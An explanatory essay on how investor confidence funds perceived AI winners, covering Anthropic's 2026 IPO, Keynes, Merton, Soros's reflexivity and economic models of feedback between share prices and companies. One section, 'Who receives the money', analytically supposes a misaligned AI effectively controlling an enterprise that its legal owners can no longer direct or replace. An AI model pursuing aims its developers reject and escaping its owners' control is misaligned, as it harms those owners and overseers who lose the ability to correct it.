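# How capital flows to perceived AI winners, and whether investors would finance an AI-run enterprise

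## How investors' beliefs can change a company's prospects

Investors' belief in a company may help it succeed by giving it money to do things that poorer rivals cannot. In this process, called funding feedback, a high valuation lets a company raise money more cheaply, the money improves the company, and the improvement supports the valuation. Funding feedback matters most where companies must spend heavily long before anyone knows who has won, as in building advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, spent nearly $9 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

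Can a company win because investors expect it to and fund it accordingly? Would investors and business partners still fund it if it were run by an AI system, perhaps one with aims its makers would reject? Answering these questions requires a few terms from finance.

### Shares, debt and valuation

A company can raise outside money by borrowing or by selling part of itself. Borrowing creates debt, which the US securities regulator, the SEC (2024), defines as an amount owed for borrowed money, due on an agreed date and typically with interest. A share (also called stock or equity) is a small part of the ownership of a company. Ordinary shareholders can typically vote for the board of directors and may receive dividends, which are payments out of profit. If the owners sell the company, lenders usually collect in full before ordinary shareholders collect anything. A lender therefore mainly needs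 the company to survive, while a shareholder gains more as the company becomes more successful, so confidence that a company will dominate its industry shows most clearly in its share price.

A company's valuation is the price investors put on the whole company. In its simplest form, it is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares, though nobody has to pay that total. It depends on which shares one counts. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in its initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026, at $83 a share. Khaleej Times put the resulting valuation at about $1.5 trillion with securities such as stock options and restricted stock, and at about $1.1 trillion without them.

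A company's fundamentals are what it can earn for its owners, not what its shares sell for. They depend on its products, customers, costs and rivals. A valuation is investors' estimate of those fundamentals, and it can be too high or too low.

The cost of capital is the return a company must offer, or the share of itself it must give up, to raise money. O'Reilly's *The Cost of Capital*, a textbook chapter, treats the returns investors expect on a firm's shares and bonds (tradable loans) as the firm's cost of attracting their money. The cost of a loan is easy to see because the contract states the interest. A share carries no interest, but a company that sells one gives up part of all its future profits.

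Most share trading brings the company no money. Capital flows to a firm only when it issues shares, and the rest of the time investors trade with one another (Bond, Edmans and Goldstein, 2012, *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*). Funding feedback therefore depends on the valuation when the company sells. On Anthropic's first day on the stock exchange, its shares closed at $97.17, 17% above the $83 offer price (WGCU, 2026, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*). That gain went to the people who had bought at the offer price. The company's seven founders also sold more than 23 million of their own shares in the offering, worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price, and received the proceeds themselves. The company raised its own money from the rest of the offering, which totalled 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026), and from a separate private sale.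 Had it sold its part of the offering at the first day's closing price, it would have raised over $15 billion more.

### What a company gives up to raise $10 billion

Suppose a company sells new shares to raise $10 billion. The existing owners keep their shares but now own a smaller percentage of the company, which is called dilution. The amount of dilution depends on the company's valuation.

Investors and founders first agree on a pre-money valuation, which is what the company is worth before the new money arrives. Adding the new money gives the post-money valuation. The new investors' share of the company is the money they put in divided by the post-money valuation. Holloway's *Pre-Money and Post-Money Valuation*, a guide to start-up finance, gives the example of a company worth $3 million that raises $1 million. The company is then worth $4 million, and in the simplest case the new investors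 own 25%. The table applies the same arithmetic to the $10 billion.

| | Low valuation | High valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation before the sale | $40 billion | $190 billion |
| New money | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Valuation after the sale | $50 billion | $200 billion |
| New investors' share | 20% | 5% |
| Earlier owners' share | 80% | 95% |
| New investors' stake if the company is later worth $400 billion | $80 billion | $20 billion |

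At the low valuation, the company gives up a stake four times as large for the same sum. If it reaches $400 billion after five years without selling more shares, investors who took 20% earn about 52% a year and those who took 5% earn about 15%, and these returns are what the company's funding costs it.

The owners might instead sell 20% in either case. The company would then raise $10 billion at the low valuation and $47.5 billion at the high one. Between two rivals with equally good engineers, that gap could decide which can afford the larger data centre. The effect also builds up over time. Three sales of 20% leave the original owners with 51% of the company, whereas three sales of 5% leave them with 86%. In May 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, selling only about 6.7% of itself.

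Investors may pay a high price for shares because they expect the company to earn more, and they may be right, so a high valuation does not always mean a poor return. *The Stock Market and Investment* (Morck, Shleifer and Vishny, 1990) argues that a firm has no especially good time to sell shares as long as the market prices them correctly, and that its cost of capital becomes irrationally low only when investors are too optimistic. Whether or not a high valuation is justified, the existing owners give up a smaller part of the company to raise a given amount, so funding feedback does not require investors to be mistaken.

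### What else a high valuation buys

Companies often pay staff partly in shares. Setting aside $1 billion of shares for employees takes about 2% of a company worth $50 billion and about 0.5% of one worth $200 billion, so the company investors favour can outbid its rival for an engineer while diluting its owners less. This advantage is limited because an employee who receives shares at a high price has less room to gain and more to lose if the price falls.

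A company can also pay for acquisitions with its shares. To buy a smaller firm for $5 billion in newly issued shares, the company worth $50 billion must give that firm's owners about 9% of the combined business, and the company worth $200 billion about 2.4%. If the buyer's shares turn out to have been overpriced, those owners bear part of the loss.

Credit also becomes easier to obtain. Morck and colleagues reason that lenders look at a company's market value when deciding how much to lend and on what terms, partly because a valuable company could sell its assets for more if it had to repay quickly. Bond and colleagues add that share prices influence credit-rating agencies, whose ratings affect how much a firm can borrow. However, in the American data that Morck and colleagues examined, firms as a whole borrowed less after share prices had risen. The researchers' explanation was that companies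 turn to debt when they are short of cash.

The effect on customers is harder to measure. A bank that builds its software around one supplier's AI model would have to make expensive changes if the supplier closed, so it has reason to prefer a supplier that investors will keep funding. In *Feedback from Stock Prices to Cash Flows*, Subrahmanyam and Titman (2001) present a theoretical model of this situation. Customers, employees and suppliers all learn about the company from its share price, and each group's decisions make the company more or less attractive to the others. Engineers, for example, are more willing to join a firm with loyal customers, who are in turn more willing to stay if the firm keeps its engineers. A relatively small move in the share price can therefore set off a cascade of decisions that changes the company's value by much more. This can happen in either direction, so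 a fall in the price can drive away the people the company needs in order to recover.

### When a price changes a company's fortunes

A company can succeed after its shares rise without any funding feedback. People may mistake this for feedback because they often confuse four different things.

A share price can forecast a company's success without contributing to it. Bond and colleagues cite earlier research in which futures prices (a future is a contract to trade later at a price fixed now) improved on traditional weather forecasts, though trading doesn't affect the weather. Similarly, traders may bid up a company's shares because they notice it has a strong product, but the product would have sold just as well without the higher share price. Morck and colleagues call this the "passive informant" view, in which managers already know whatever they could learn from the price.

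Shares can also be mispriced without affecting the company's business. Mistaken traders then lose money to better-informed ones, but the company makes the same products for the same customers. Even a firm that sells overpriced shares may not run its business differently. Morck and colleagues relay an argument by the economists Blanchard, Rhee and Summers that a sensible manager would put the proceeds into financial securities rather than unprofitable projects. Consistent with this, business investment in the United States did not seem to rise sharply during the share boom of the late 1920s, and it did not collapse after the crash of 1987.

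Some people buy a stock simply because its price has risen. They need no opinion about the company if they hope to resell the shares for more. Such buying can produce a bubble, in which the price exceeds what fundamentals justify because buyers expect to resell or hold mistaken beliefs. Each purchase encourages the next, even if nothing changes at the company. Investors who bought Anthropic shares at the opening price of $111.50 had lost about 13% on paper by the end of the day, but neither the initial jump nor the later fall changed how much money Anthropic had received.

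Finally, a price can change the company's fortunes, and only this effect concerns the two questions above. Bond and colleagues describe prices that both reflect and affect a firm's cash flows, which the investor George Soros calls reflexivity. Goldstein (2023) reviews the literature on this "feedback effect" in *Information in Financial Markets and Its Real Effects*. The effect can work through money, information or pressure. Information matters when, for example, a manager announces a takeover, sees the company's shares fall and cancels the deal. Pressure matters because managers who fear dismissal, or whose pay depends on the share price, may invest in whatever shareholders currently like.

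A bubble can become a case of this last kind once the company sells shares. In *Do Stock Price Bubbles Influence Corporate Investment?*, Gilchrist, Himmelberg and Huberman (2005) argue that firms can exploit a bubble by issuing shares at inflated prices, which lowers their cost of capital and raises real investment. They used analysts' disagreement about future earnings as a sign of conditions in which bubbles form, and found that more disagreement led firms to issue more shares.

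A high valuation can improve a company's prospects and still be too high. A company might be worth $40 billion with ordinary access to money. If investors value it at $190 billion, it can raise money cheaply and might use it to build a business worth $90 billion. The investors' belief would have more than doubled the company's worth, but anyone who bought at the $190 billion valuation would have lost over half their money. The belief would be fully self-fulfilling only if the company grew to be worth $190 billion.

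Early evidence suggested that share prices have only a limited effect on companies' investment. Morck and colleagues asked whether a manager who already knew the firm's future sales and cash flow would still pay attention to its share price. They took annual data on American companies from 1960 to 1987 (93 firms at the start, 1,032 at the end) and measured how well share returns explained changes in investment. On their own, returns on a firm's shares relative to the market explained 13% of the variation. When the analysis also included growth in sales and cash flow, the returns added only about 4%. They concluded that the stock market may not be a complete sideshow but is not very central either.

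Bond and colleagues dispute the inference. The average shows that most firms ignore most price movements, but the few times a firm does respond may be the important ones, for instance when it abandons a disastrous project. The sample is also a poor guide to young companies. Established firms can pay for much of their investment out of profits, and Morck and colleagues expected the financing route to matter more for new firms and for firms that cannot borrow enough for all their profitable projects. In line with this, they found that the level of the stock market and a measure of investor mood together explained 44% of the yearly variation in the number of IPOs, though they were cautious about the result because they had only 28 years of data. An AI developer that needs tens of billions of dollars from outsiders is more like the new firms than the established ones.

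### Who receives the money

The recipient may be any of three quite different things.

An AI developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, is a human-run company that builds advanced AI models. Its shareholders have the usual rights against the people who make its main decisions. Almost everything known about large-scale investment in AI concerns companies like these.

In a human-owned business managed by an AI, the AI makes the main decisions, such as what to sell, whom to hire and how to spend. Investors worry largely about its competence and honesty, as they would with a human manager. If the results are bad, the owners can in principle switch the AI off and appoint someone else.

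The situation is different when a misaligned AI effectively controls an enterprise. Such an AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The legal owner may be a person or an ordinary company, but can no longer direct the enterprise or replace the AI. Outsiders may or may not know this.

Evidence about one of these recipients does not necessarily apply to another. The buyers of Anthropic's shares showed that many investors will pay a high price for part of a leading AI developer with human managers and a published prospectus, but not that they would let Claude run the company. The success of a small AI-managed shop would also reveal little about whether investors would knowingly finance a system that its owners could not remove.

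The two cases differ in what a share is worth to its holder. In the example above, valuing 5% of a $400 billion company at $20 billion assumed an enforceable claim, meaning a right to repayment or profit that a court or other power can make the debtor honour. Investors in a human-run developer can mostly take this for granted and focus on whether the company will win. But they could be certain that an enterprise controlled by a misaligned AI would win and still have good reason not to fund it, because a vote for directors who control nothing, or a claim on profits that no court can collect, is worth little however large the profits are.

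## 1936 to 2013: from self-fulfilling prophecies to Soros's theory of reflexivity

In 1936 the British economist John Maynard Keynes noted in a footnote to *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* that a company with very highly priced shares can raise money by issuing more of them on good terms, which has the same effect as borrowing at a low rate of interest. This is the first half of funding feedback. Keynes did not ask whether the money could make the company worth its price. Half a century later the investor George Soros built a theory around that question.

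### Keynes's beauty contest

In the same chapter, Keynes gave his best-known account of how investors choose shares. He compared professional investing to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose picks come closest to the average choice. A reader who wants to win should ignore her own taste and pick the faces she expects others to pick, knowing that they are doing the same.

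In Keynes's example, an investor who thinks a share is worth 30 should not buy it at 25 if she expects the market to value it at 20 in three months. By the same logic, she might pay 35 if she expected to sell at 40. This can happen without anyone being fooled, and Keynes compared it to musical chairs, which people play with enthusiasm though they all know that someone will end up without a seat. Patient investors cannot be relied on to correct the price, because they need more money to sit out the swings and, Keynes observed, the committees and boards that manage investment funds tend to regard them as rash.

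The contest explains why money can flow into a supposed winner even if many of the investors privately doubt it. But winning votes doesn't make a face prettier, so the contest leaves out the way that attracting investors may well make a company stronger.

Outside the contest, Keynes did connect share prices to business investment. He reasoned that nobody would build a new business for more than it costs to buy a similar one, but that people may spend extravagantly on a project if they can sell it on the stock exchange at an immediate profit. He worried that this would make investment unstable and misdirect it. He also thought confidence was easier to lose than to restore, because either speculators or lenders can cause a collapse by losing it, but a recovery needs both to regain it.

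### Merton's bank

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the American sociologist Robert K. Merton (1948) described a case in which a belief does change the thing it is about. His fictional Last National Bank is flourishing in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its debts. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings. Even a sound bank cannot turn all its loans and investments into cash at once, so each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors more reason to hurry, and the bank fails.

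Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to behave in ways that make it come true. He added that the prophet will then cite the outcome as proof of having been right all along. For the same reason, a company's success cannot by itself show whether a high share price caused that success or only predicted it.

According to Merton, an average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations during the 1920s, and 2,276 a year in the four years around the 1929 crash. After the government began insuring deposits and passed other banking laws, the average over twelve years was 28. He concluded that institutions can stop a self-fulfilling prophecy by removing people's reason to panic. The figures fit his account, but we can't tell from them how many of the banks that failed earlier were sound. Failures may also have fallen because the weakest banks had already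 closed and the economy later recovered.

Merton's example ends when the bank fails, so he did not have to consider how people revise a belief as its effects appear, which investors do every day. Success is also harder to bring about than ruin. A rumour can close a bank in two days, but confidence will not make a product work if the engineers cannot build it. Merton briefly mentioned the "suicidal prophecy", which prevents itself from coming true, but set it aside. Investors may produce one if they all expect an industry to be very profitable and fund so many competitors that the profits disappear.

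### Soros's two functions

Soros studied at the London School of Economics, where he chose the philosopher Karl Popper as his tutor, and then made a fortune running a hedge fund. He published his theory in *The Alchemy of Finance* in 1987 and restated it in a 2013 article for the *Journal of Economic Methodology*, starting from two principles. Fallibility means that people's overall view of a situation they take part in is always biased, inconsistent or both. Reflexivity means that these imperfect views influence the situation, because people act on them.

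Thinking therefore has two functions. Let x be the situation and y the participants' view of it. In the cognitive function, y = f(x), people observe the situation and form a view. In the participating function, x = φ(y), they act on that view and change the situation. Soros also calls the participating function the manipulative function, to stress that people act with a purpose. For a company, x could be its fundamentals and y its valuation. Substituting one equation into the other gives y = f(φ(y)), so the valuation depends partly on itself.

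A function normally gives an answer once it has an input, but Soros argues that neither of these functions has an independent input, because each takes what the other produces. *The Soros Lectures* (Soros, 2010) contrasts whether it is raining, which does not depend on what anyone thinks, with the statement "This is a revolutionary moment", whose truth depends on the effect the statement has.

Robert Solow, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubted that Soros understood simultaneous equations, which have several unknowns that must be found together, according to The New York Review of Books. Two quantities that depend on each other can still have definite values. Suppose a company would be worth $40 billion apart from the effect of its valuation, and each dollar of valuation adds 50 cents to its worth by letting it raise money more cheaply. If investors value the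 company at exactly what it is worth, both figures are $80 billion, because $40 billion plus half of $80 billion is $80 billion. Investors who started at $100 billion would find the company worth $90 billion. If they lowered the valuation to $90 billion, they would find it worth $85 billion, and so on towards $80 billion.

Solow's objection shows that circularity alone doesn't rule out an answer. Soros's argument from fallibility is better. The calculation works only if investors judge the company accurately and each extra dollar brings the same benefit. In practice, investors make mistakes and change their minds, and a company may have a good use for its first billion dollars but not its tenth. The functions f and φ then change during the process, so nobody can work out the result in advance. Economists later built formal models to find out when such feedback settles down and when it keeps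 growing.

Soros also claims that reflexivity requires fallibility. This claim is too strong for funding feedback, which can also occur when investors are right.

### The stages of a boom and bust

Feedback can correct or reinforce an error. If investors overvalue a company, then see poor results and lower the price, their views move closer to reality. Soros calls this negative feedback. In positive feedback, the high price improves the company's results somewhat, and investors take this as confirmation and push the price up further than the improvement justifies. Economists usually expect markets to move towards equilibrium, where expectations match reality. Soros treats equilibrium as an extreme case of negative feedback.

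He argues that every bubble combines a real trend with a misconception about it. A typical boom and bust develops in the following order:

1. Earnings start to rise, but investors have not yet noticed.
2. Investors recognise the trend, and their expectations reinforce it.
3. Earnings or expectations falter, which tests the boom and may end it.
4. If the boom survives, investors become convinced, and a setback in earnings no longer shakes them.
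5. Expectations move further from reality until reality cannot sustain them and investors recognise their mistake.
6. In a "twilight period", people keep investing although they no longer believe in the boom.
7. The trend turns down, prices lose their last support, and the market crashes.
8. Pessimism goes too far, earnings stabilise, and prices partly recover.

Crashes tend to be faster than booms because falling prices force people who invested borrowed money to sell. Soros illustrates the twilight period by quoting Chuck Prince, then head of Citigroup, who said he had to keep dancing as long as the music was playing. Prince was in much the same position as Keynes's players of musical chairs.

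The sequence is easier to recognise afterwards than at the time. When earnings disappoint, investors must judge whether the boom will survive or has begun to end before the outcome is clear. In a 2010 paper, Soros called the exact turning point inherently unpredictable.

### Conglomerates: higher earnings per share without better businesses

Soros based his original model on the late-1960s boom in conglomerates, which are companies that own many unrelated businesses. These conglomerates grew largely by buying other companies, and investors judged them by earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares).

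In a hypothetical example, a conglomerate earns $10 million a year and has 10 million shares, so it earns $1 a share. Investors expect rapid growth and pay $30 a share, or 30 times earnings. Another company also earns $10 million, but nobody expects it to grow, and its owners will sell it for $100 million, or 10 times earnings. The conglomerate pays them with 3.33 million new shares worth $30 each.

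| | Before the purchase | After, at 30 times earnings | After, at 10 times earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly earnings | $10 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Number of shares | 10 million | 13.33 million | 13.33 million |
| Earnings per share | $1.00 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Share price | $30 | $45 | $15 |
| Value of all shares | $300 million | $600 million | $200 million |

Earnings per share have risen by 50%, though neither business has improved. Investors who mistake this for ordinary growth have a reason to keep paying 30 times earnings, which lifts the share price to $45. The combined company then has a market value of $600 million, although the two businesses were worth $400 million separately.

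This growth gets harder to sustain. To raise earnings per share by another 50% on the same terms, the conglomerate must next buy companies that earn $20 million, then companies that earn $40 million. Because it has to double in size each time, it will eventually run out of suitable companies to buy. If investors then decide that its shares are worth only 10 times earnings, the price falls to $15. Buying another company at 10 times earnings no longer raises earnings per share, so the lower share price also removes the source of growth.

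The original shareholders may still have gained. If 10 times earnings was the right price from the start, their shares were really worth $100 million before the purchase. Afterwards they owned 75% of a business worth $200 million, a stake of $150 million. The extra $50 million came from the other company's owners, who accepted overpriced shares.

In a 2009 lecture, Soros said that inflated expectations had let the conglomerates improve their earnings until reality could no longer match those expectations. After a twilight period, share prices fell, hidden problems surfaced and earnings collapsed. The president of one conglomerate, Ogden Corporation, told him, "I have no audience to play to."

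### Mortgage trusts: cheap money that built houses

Another of Soros's cases, mortgage trusts, is closer to funding feedback because the trusts raised new money by selling shares to the public and lent it out, often to builders. In a 1970 investment note, Soros argued that analysts could not value these trusts by first forecasting their earnings, because the earnings would depend on what investors would pay for the shares. Capital Gains, a finance newsletter, describes the note as his first detailed statement of the idea.

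Suppose a trust has 10 million shares and has lent out $100 million, or $10 a share. It earns 12% on its loans, or $12 million, which is $1.20 a share. Investors like the trust enough to pay $20 a share, twice the value of the loans behind it. The trust sells 5 million new shares for $100 million and lends that money at 12% too. It now earns $24 million on 15 million shares, or $1.60 a share. If it had sold the new shares for $10, it would have needed to issue 10 million of them, and earnings would have stayed at $1.20 a share. The high share price produced the growth in earnings per share that seemed to justify it.

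The trusts were soon large enough to affect the property market. In late 1970, the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston (1970) counted 45 trusts that specialised in construction and development loans, with combined assets of more than $2 billion. These trusts made 7% to 10% of all construction loans by value.

In his general account of property booms, Soros explains how lending on this scale can hide its own risks. When credit is plentiful, more people can buy, prices rise and fewer borrowers default. Lenders, who assume that a building's value does not depend on how easily people can borrow, take this as a sign of safety and relax their standards. If lending then slows, borrowers have to sell, and the buildings securing the loans lose value. By the mid-1970s, many of the trusts' loans had gone bad. A trust whose share price was falling also lost its means of growth, since selling new shares raises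 earnings per share only if they sell for more than the value of the loans behind them.

A boom can also end because of a decision made elsewhere. In the 1970s, banks judged countries such as Brazil by their ratios of debt to national income and exports. Soros points out that the lending itself improved these ratios, which encouraged the banks to lend more. The US central bank raised interest rates in 1980 to fight inflation, and the lending boom collapsed in 1982.

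In each case, the high price or easy credit improved the figures that investors or lenders used to judge whether it was justified, so earnings per share and debt ratios could not serve as an independent check. For that, an investor would have had to ask whether the acquired businesses were selling more, or whether the builders could repay if credit became scarce.

### The debate of 2013

Economists paid little attention to these ideas for a long time. In *The Theory of Reflexivity*, a speech to an economics conference, Soros (1994) complained that people took him very seriously but almost completely ignored his theory. Interest grew after the financial crisis of 2008. In 2013 the *Journal of Economic Methodology* prepared a special issue on reflexivity, and its editors invited Soros to write an article and 18 scholars to respond. INET Oxford, an economics institute that took part, reported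 a strong consensus that he had raised fundamental issues. The accompanying workshop was held at Central European University, which Soros founded, so the audience may have been less sceptical than others would have been.

Some critics thought the idea was obvious. Soros agreed that it is common sense that beliefs affect events, but said economists had ignored this to make their theories as certain as physics. He exaggerated. Morck and colleagues had studied the effect of share prices on investment in 1990, and Bond and colleagues reviewed a body of related research in 2012. His criticism of behavioural economists, who study errors of judgement, was better founded. He said they had explained why people misprice shares but had not asked how the mispricing affects companies.

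The idea was also not new, as Soros accepted when he listed Keynes, Merton and Popper among his predecessors. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, notes that other scholars had rediscovered or renamed Merton's concept several times. Davis (2013), in *Soros's reflexivity concept in a complex world*, identified the pair of feedback loops that join Soros's two functions as his contribution. This seems fair. Keynes had explained how a high price encourages investment, and Merton had explained how a belief can bring about the events that confirm it. Soros combined the two and followed the process through to its reversal. Davis, one of the journal's editors, later developed the loops into a model of a financial cycle.

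The theory is harder to defend against the charge that it cannot be tested. Popper held that a scientific theory must make predictions that could turn out to be false. Soros's theory allows feedback to be positive or negative and to change direction at any time, so it can be made to fit almost any price chart. Soros conceded that his theory does not meet Popper's requirement, but said that the standard economic theory of efficient markets does not meet it either. He argued that social science needed its own methods because researchers cannot observe what participants were thinking, and so cannot repeat a social event under the same conditions.

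Notturno (2013), in *Soros and Popper*, replied that Soros had misunderstood some of Popper's ideas, and that reflexivity may not be unique to social science or need a special method. In a postscript, Soros accepted the economist Eric Beinhocker's view that the natural and social sciences lie on a spectrum, and wrote that separating them could do more harm than good in the long term.

He also offered his trading record as evidence that the theory works, though it is weak evidence because a gifted trader might have done as well with another theory or with none. Soros added that his approach had succeeded in markets where he could buy and sell easily, but not in private companies. In a liquid market he could compare his expectations with the price every day and sell when he was wrong, whereas an investor in a private company often cannot sell.

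Researchers can still test parts of the theory. Gilchrist and colleagues, for example, tested whether overvalued companies issue more shares, and researchers can also test whether those companies then perform better. Positive results would support funding feedback but would not establish Soros's whole sequence of stages.

Another criticism, argued by Bronk in *Reflexivity unpacked* (2014), is that Soros largely ignores the shared stories and mental models that align investors when the future is uncertain. This alignment matters because if some investors overestimated a company and others underestimated it by similar amounts, their errors would largely cancel out. Instead, people learn from one another, catch one another's enthusiasm and copy whatever counts as best practice, and Keynes's contest rewards them for agreeing. Bronk concluded that markets become unstable when too few participants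 think differently enough to notice that something is wrong.

Soros's article partly answers Bronk's criticism. Soros allows for people to influence one another's views directly and says that investors' errors may be correlated, but he does not explain how a misconception spreads or why investors come to believe one story over another. Bronk's criticism therefore fills a gap in the theory. It is also a reason to watch how much investors disagree as well as how high prices are, because a boom is more fragile when nobody is left to argue against it.

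### Does the theory help language models forecast?

*Reflexivity as Prompt* (Park, 2026) tested whether information about reflexivity helps AI language models predict the stock market. Three models forecast whether an index of large American companies would rise or fall the following month. The test covered two 72-month periods, one around the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s and the other around the 2008 financial crisis. Park removed the dates and rescaled the figures to make the models less likely to recognise the periods from their training.

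With the simplest instructions, a model received past prices and a description of the stages of a boom and bust. Fuller versions added company earnings, then an explanation of reflexivity, and finally an account of how reflexivity works at each stage. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts with the simplest and fullest instructions.

| Model | 60 months of history: simplest | 60 months: fullest | 36 months of history: simplest | 36 months: fullest |
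|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.8% | 59.0% | 54.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.9% | 59.0% | 54.9% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.2% | 52.8% | 56.2% | 56.9% |

When GPT-5 saw 60 months of history, it made nine more correct forecasts out of 144 with the fuller instructions, a difference that chance could easily explain. When it saw only 36 months, it did worse with them. Even the simplest version included Soros's stages, so the experiment had no baseline that left out his theory entirely.

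The explanation of reflexivity helped the models more consistently around the 2008 crisis, when falling asset prices directly weakened the banks. In the dot-com period, it tended to make them predict a fall too early. Park compares this to a familiar problem for human traders, who may be right that a market is overvalued and still lose money because prices keep rising.

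## 1990 to 2017: economists work out when the feedback can sustain itself

Investors' optimism can help a company only if the high price lasts until the company has sold shares. Many economists doubted that a mistaken price could last that long. Suppose a share worth $50 trades at $80. An informed trader can sell it short, which means borrowing the share, selling it, and buying it back later to return it. If the price has fallen to $50 by then, she keeps the $30 difference. Economists call traders who profit from mispricing arbitrageurs. Their selling should push the price down to $50. Milton Friedman and Eugene Fama also argued that people who keep misjudging prices lose money to arbitrageurs and eventually drop out of the market.

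### Why informed traders may not correct a price

This argument assumes that the informed trader can wait for the price to correct. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues showed in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (1990) that if she can't, the price can stay wrong even when she knows exactly what the asset is worth.

Their model has two assets that pay the same fixed dividend forever, so both have a fundamental value of 1. Anyone can create or redeem the safe asset at that price. The other asset, which stands for shares, has a fixed supply, so its price depends on demand. Some investors, called noise traders, misjudge its future price by an amount that varies unpredictably, while the rest judge it correctly. All investors dislike risk, and each must sell after one period to a new generation of investors.

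An arbitrageur who sells the overpriced asset short may lose money because the noise traders could be even more optimistic when she has to buy it back. She therefore bets only a limited amount, and the price settles at

p = 1 + μ(ρ − ρ\*)/(1 + r) + μρ\*/r − 2γμ²σ²/[r(1 + r)²]

Here μ is the proportion of noise traders, ρ is their current error, ρ\* is their average error and σ² is the variance of their errors. r is both the dividend and the interest rate, and γ measures how much investors dislike risk.

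Suppose noise traders make up half the market and the interest rate is 5%. If they overestimate the next price by 0.02 only once, today's price rises by about 0.01. If they overestimate it by an average of 0.02 every period, today's price rises by 0.20, because even informed investors will pay more for shares they can sell to optimists later. The last term in the formula lowers the price, since investors want compensation for the risk that noise traders' opinions will change. If noise traders are unpredictable but not optimistic on average, shares are usually too cheap.

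Noise traders do not necessarily go broke either. Their trading makes the asset riskier, and that risk can keep its price low enough to reward those who hold it. Optimistic noise traders hold more of it than informed investors do, so they can earn a higher average return.

The model applies better to enthusiasm for a whole industry than to a mistake about one small firm. If noise traders made unrelated mistakes about many small firms, arbitrageurs could spread their bets across those firms and remove the mispricing.

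In *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny added that most arbitrageurs manage other people's money. Suppose a fund has $100 million and sells short $50 million of the shares trading at $80. If the price rises to $120, the fund loses $25 million, a quarter of its money. The manager may now expect a larger profit, but clients who see the loss may withdraw their money. She then has to buy back shares, which pushes the price up further. Arbitrageurs can therefore run out of money just when a price is most wrong, and those who foresee this will bet less from the start. Keynes had made a similar point about the committees and boards that manage investment funds.

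### Why informed traders may join in

Informed traders may even make a price less accurate. *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) considered a market in which some people buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. An informed trader who learns that a $100 share is worth $110 might normally stop buying at $110. If she expects trend followers to push the price to $125, she can profitably keep buying at $115 and sell to them later. Her early purchases also help create the trend they follow, so adding informed traders can move prices further from fundamentals.

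This result depends on who learns what and when. *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing* (2023) adds trading dates and another piece of information to the model. Prices can then overreact, underreact or move in the wrong direction, and informed trading can make them either more or less stable.

Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier explained in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003) why informed traders might hold an overpriced share even without trend followers to sell to. In their model, arbitrageurs discover a bubble one after another, and nobody knows how many others already know. No single trader can burst it, so each wants to sell shortly before enough others sell to cause a crash. If the price rises 5% a month and would fall 40% in a crash, holding for another month is profitable on average when the chance of a crash that month is below about 11%. A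 bubble can therefore continue after many professionals have recognised it. Even unimportant public news can end it by giving everyone a signal to sell at the same time.

These models explain how an inflated price might last for months or years. During that time, a company can sell shares and spend the proceeds, but none of the models covers what it would use the money for.

### When the share price changes the business

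Subrahmanyam and Titman modelled cascades in which mispricing affects the business itself, through its customers, employees and suppliers, whereas in the models above it only moves money between traders.

Suppose a company's shares fall from $51 to $49 because a large shareholder sells to raise cash. One customer avoids suppliers whose shares trade below $50, so it cancels its contract, which makes each share worth $4 less. When the price reaches $45, several engineers leave for a rival, and the resulting delays take another $7 off each share. The shares have now fallen by $13, to $38, even though the initial $2 fall reflected no bad news about the company.

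Subrahmanyam and Titman relate the strength of this effect to several factors, including the cost of obtaining information, the amount of trading by people who need to raise or invest cash, and the precision of what managers publish. If a company publishes precise figures, its customers have less to learn from the share price. If much of the trading has nothing to do with the company, a fall in the price is weaker evidence of trouble.

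Hirshleifer, Subrahmanyam and Titman argued in *Feedback and the Success of Irrational Investors* (2002) that this link can also reward people for buying shares for bad reasons. Irrational buying raises the share price, which can improve the company's cash flow, so the buyers may end up owning shares in a more valuable company. Hirshleifer and colleagues stress that the buyers' profit, unlike the noise traders' profit in the earlier model, is not a reward for bearing risk.

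Other traders may exploit the link deliberately. In *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (2008), Goldstein and Guembel describe a company that must decide whether to invest in a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. The managers do not know which it is, but they think a speculator might, so they watch the trading in the company's shares before deciding. The speculator can trade twice. Each time, another trader buys, sells or does nothing at random, and a dealer who sees only the combined orders sets the price at the company's expected value.

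Suppose the project would gain $120 million if good and lose $100 million if bad, so it gains $10 million on average. The speculator has a 50% chance of knowing which it is. If the trading shows that she does not have good news, there is a one-in-three chance that she has bad news and a two-in-three chance that she knows nothing. The project is then expected to lose about $27 million, so the managers cancel it.

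A speculator who knows nothing can profit from this by selling short twice:

1. There is a one-in-three chance that the random trader buys during her first sale and hides it. She then gets a good price for her shares. Otherwise, the price drops immediately and she makes nothing.
2. If the first sale stays hidden, there is a two-in-three chance that the second does not. The managers then suspect bad news and cancel the project.
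3. The company has given up a project that was worth doing on average, so its shares are worth less. The speculator buys back the shares she borrowed and keeps the difference.

If both sales stay hidden, the company goes ahead with the project and she still makes a small profit on average, because the first price was slightly too high. That price reflected the chance that an informed speculator would help the managers make a better decision. With these figures, an uninformed speculator would sell in the first round more than 80% of the time. These sales reduce the project's expected value to the company from about $3.3 million to $1.1 million. Managers still benefit overall from watching the market, because the speculator is sometimes informed.

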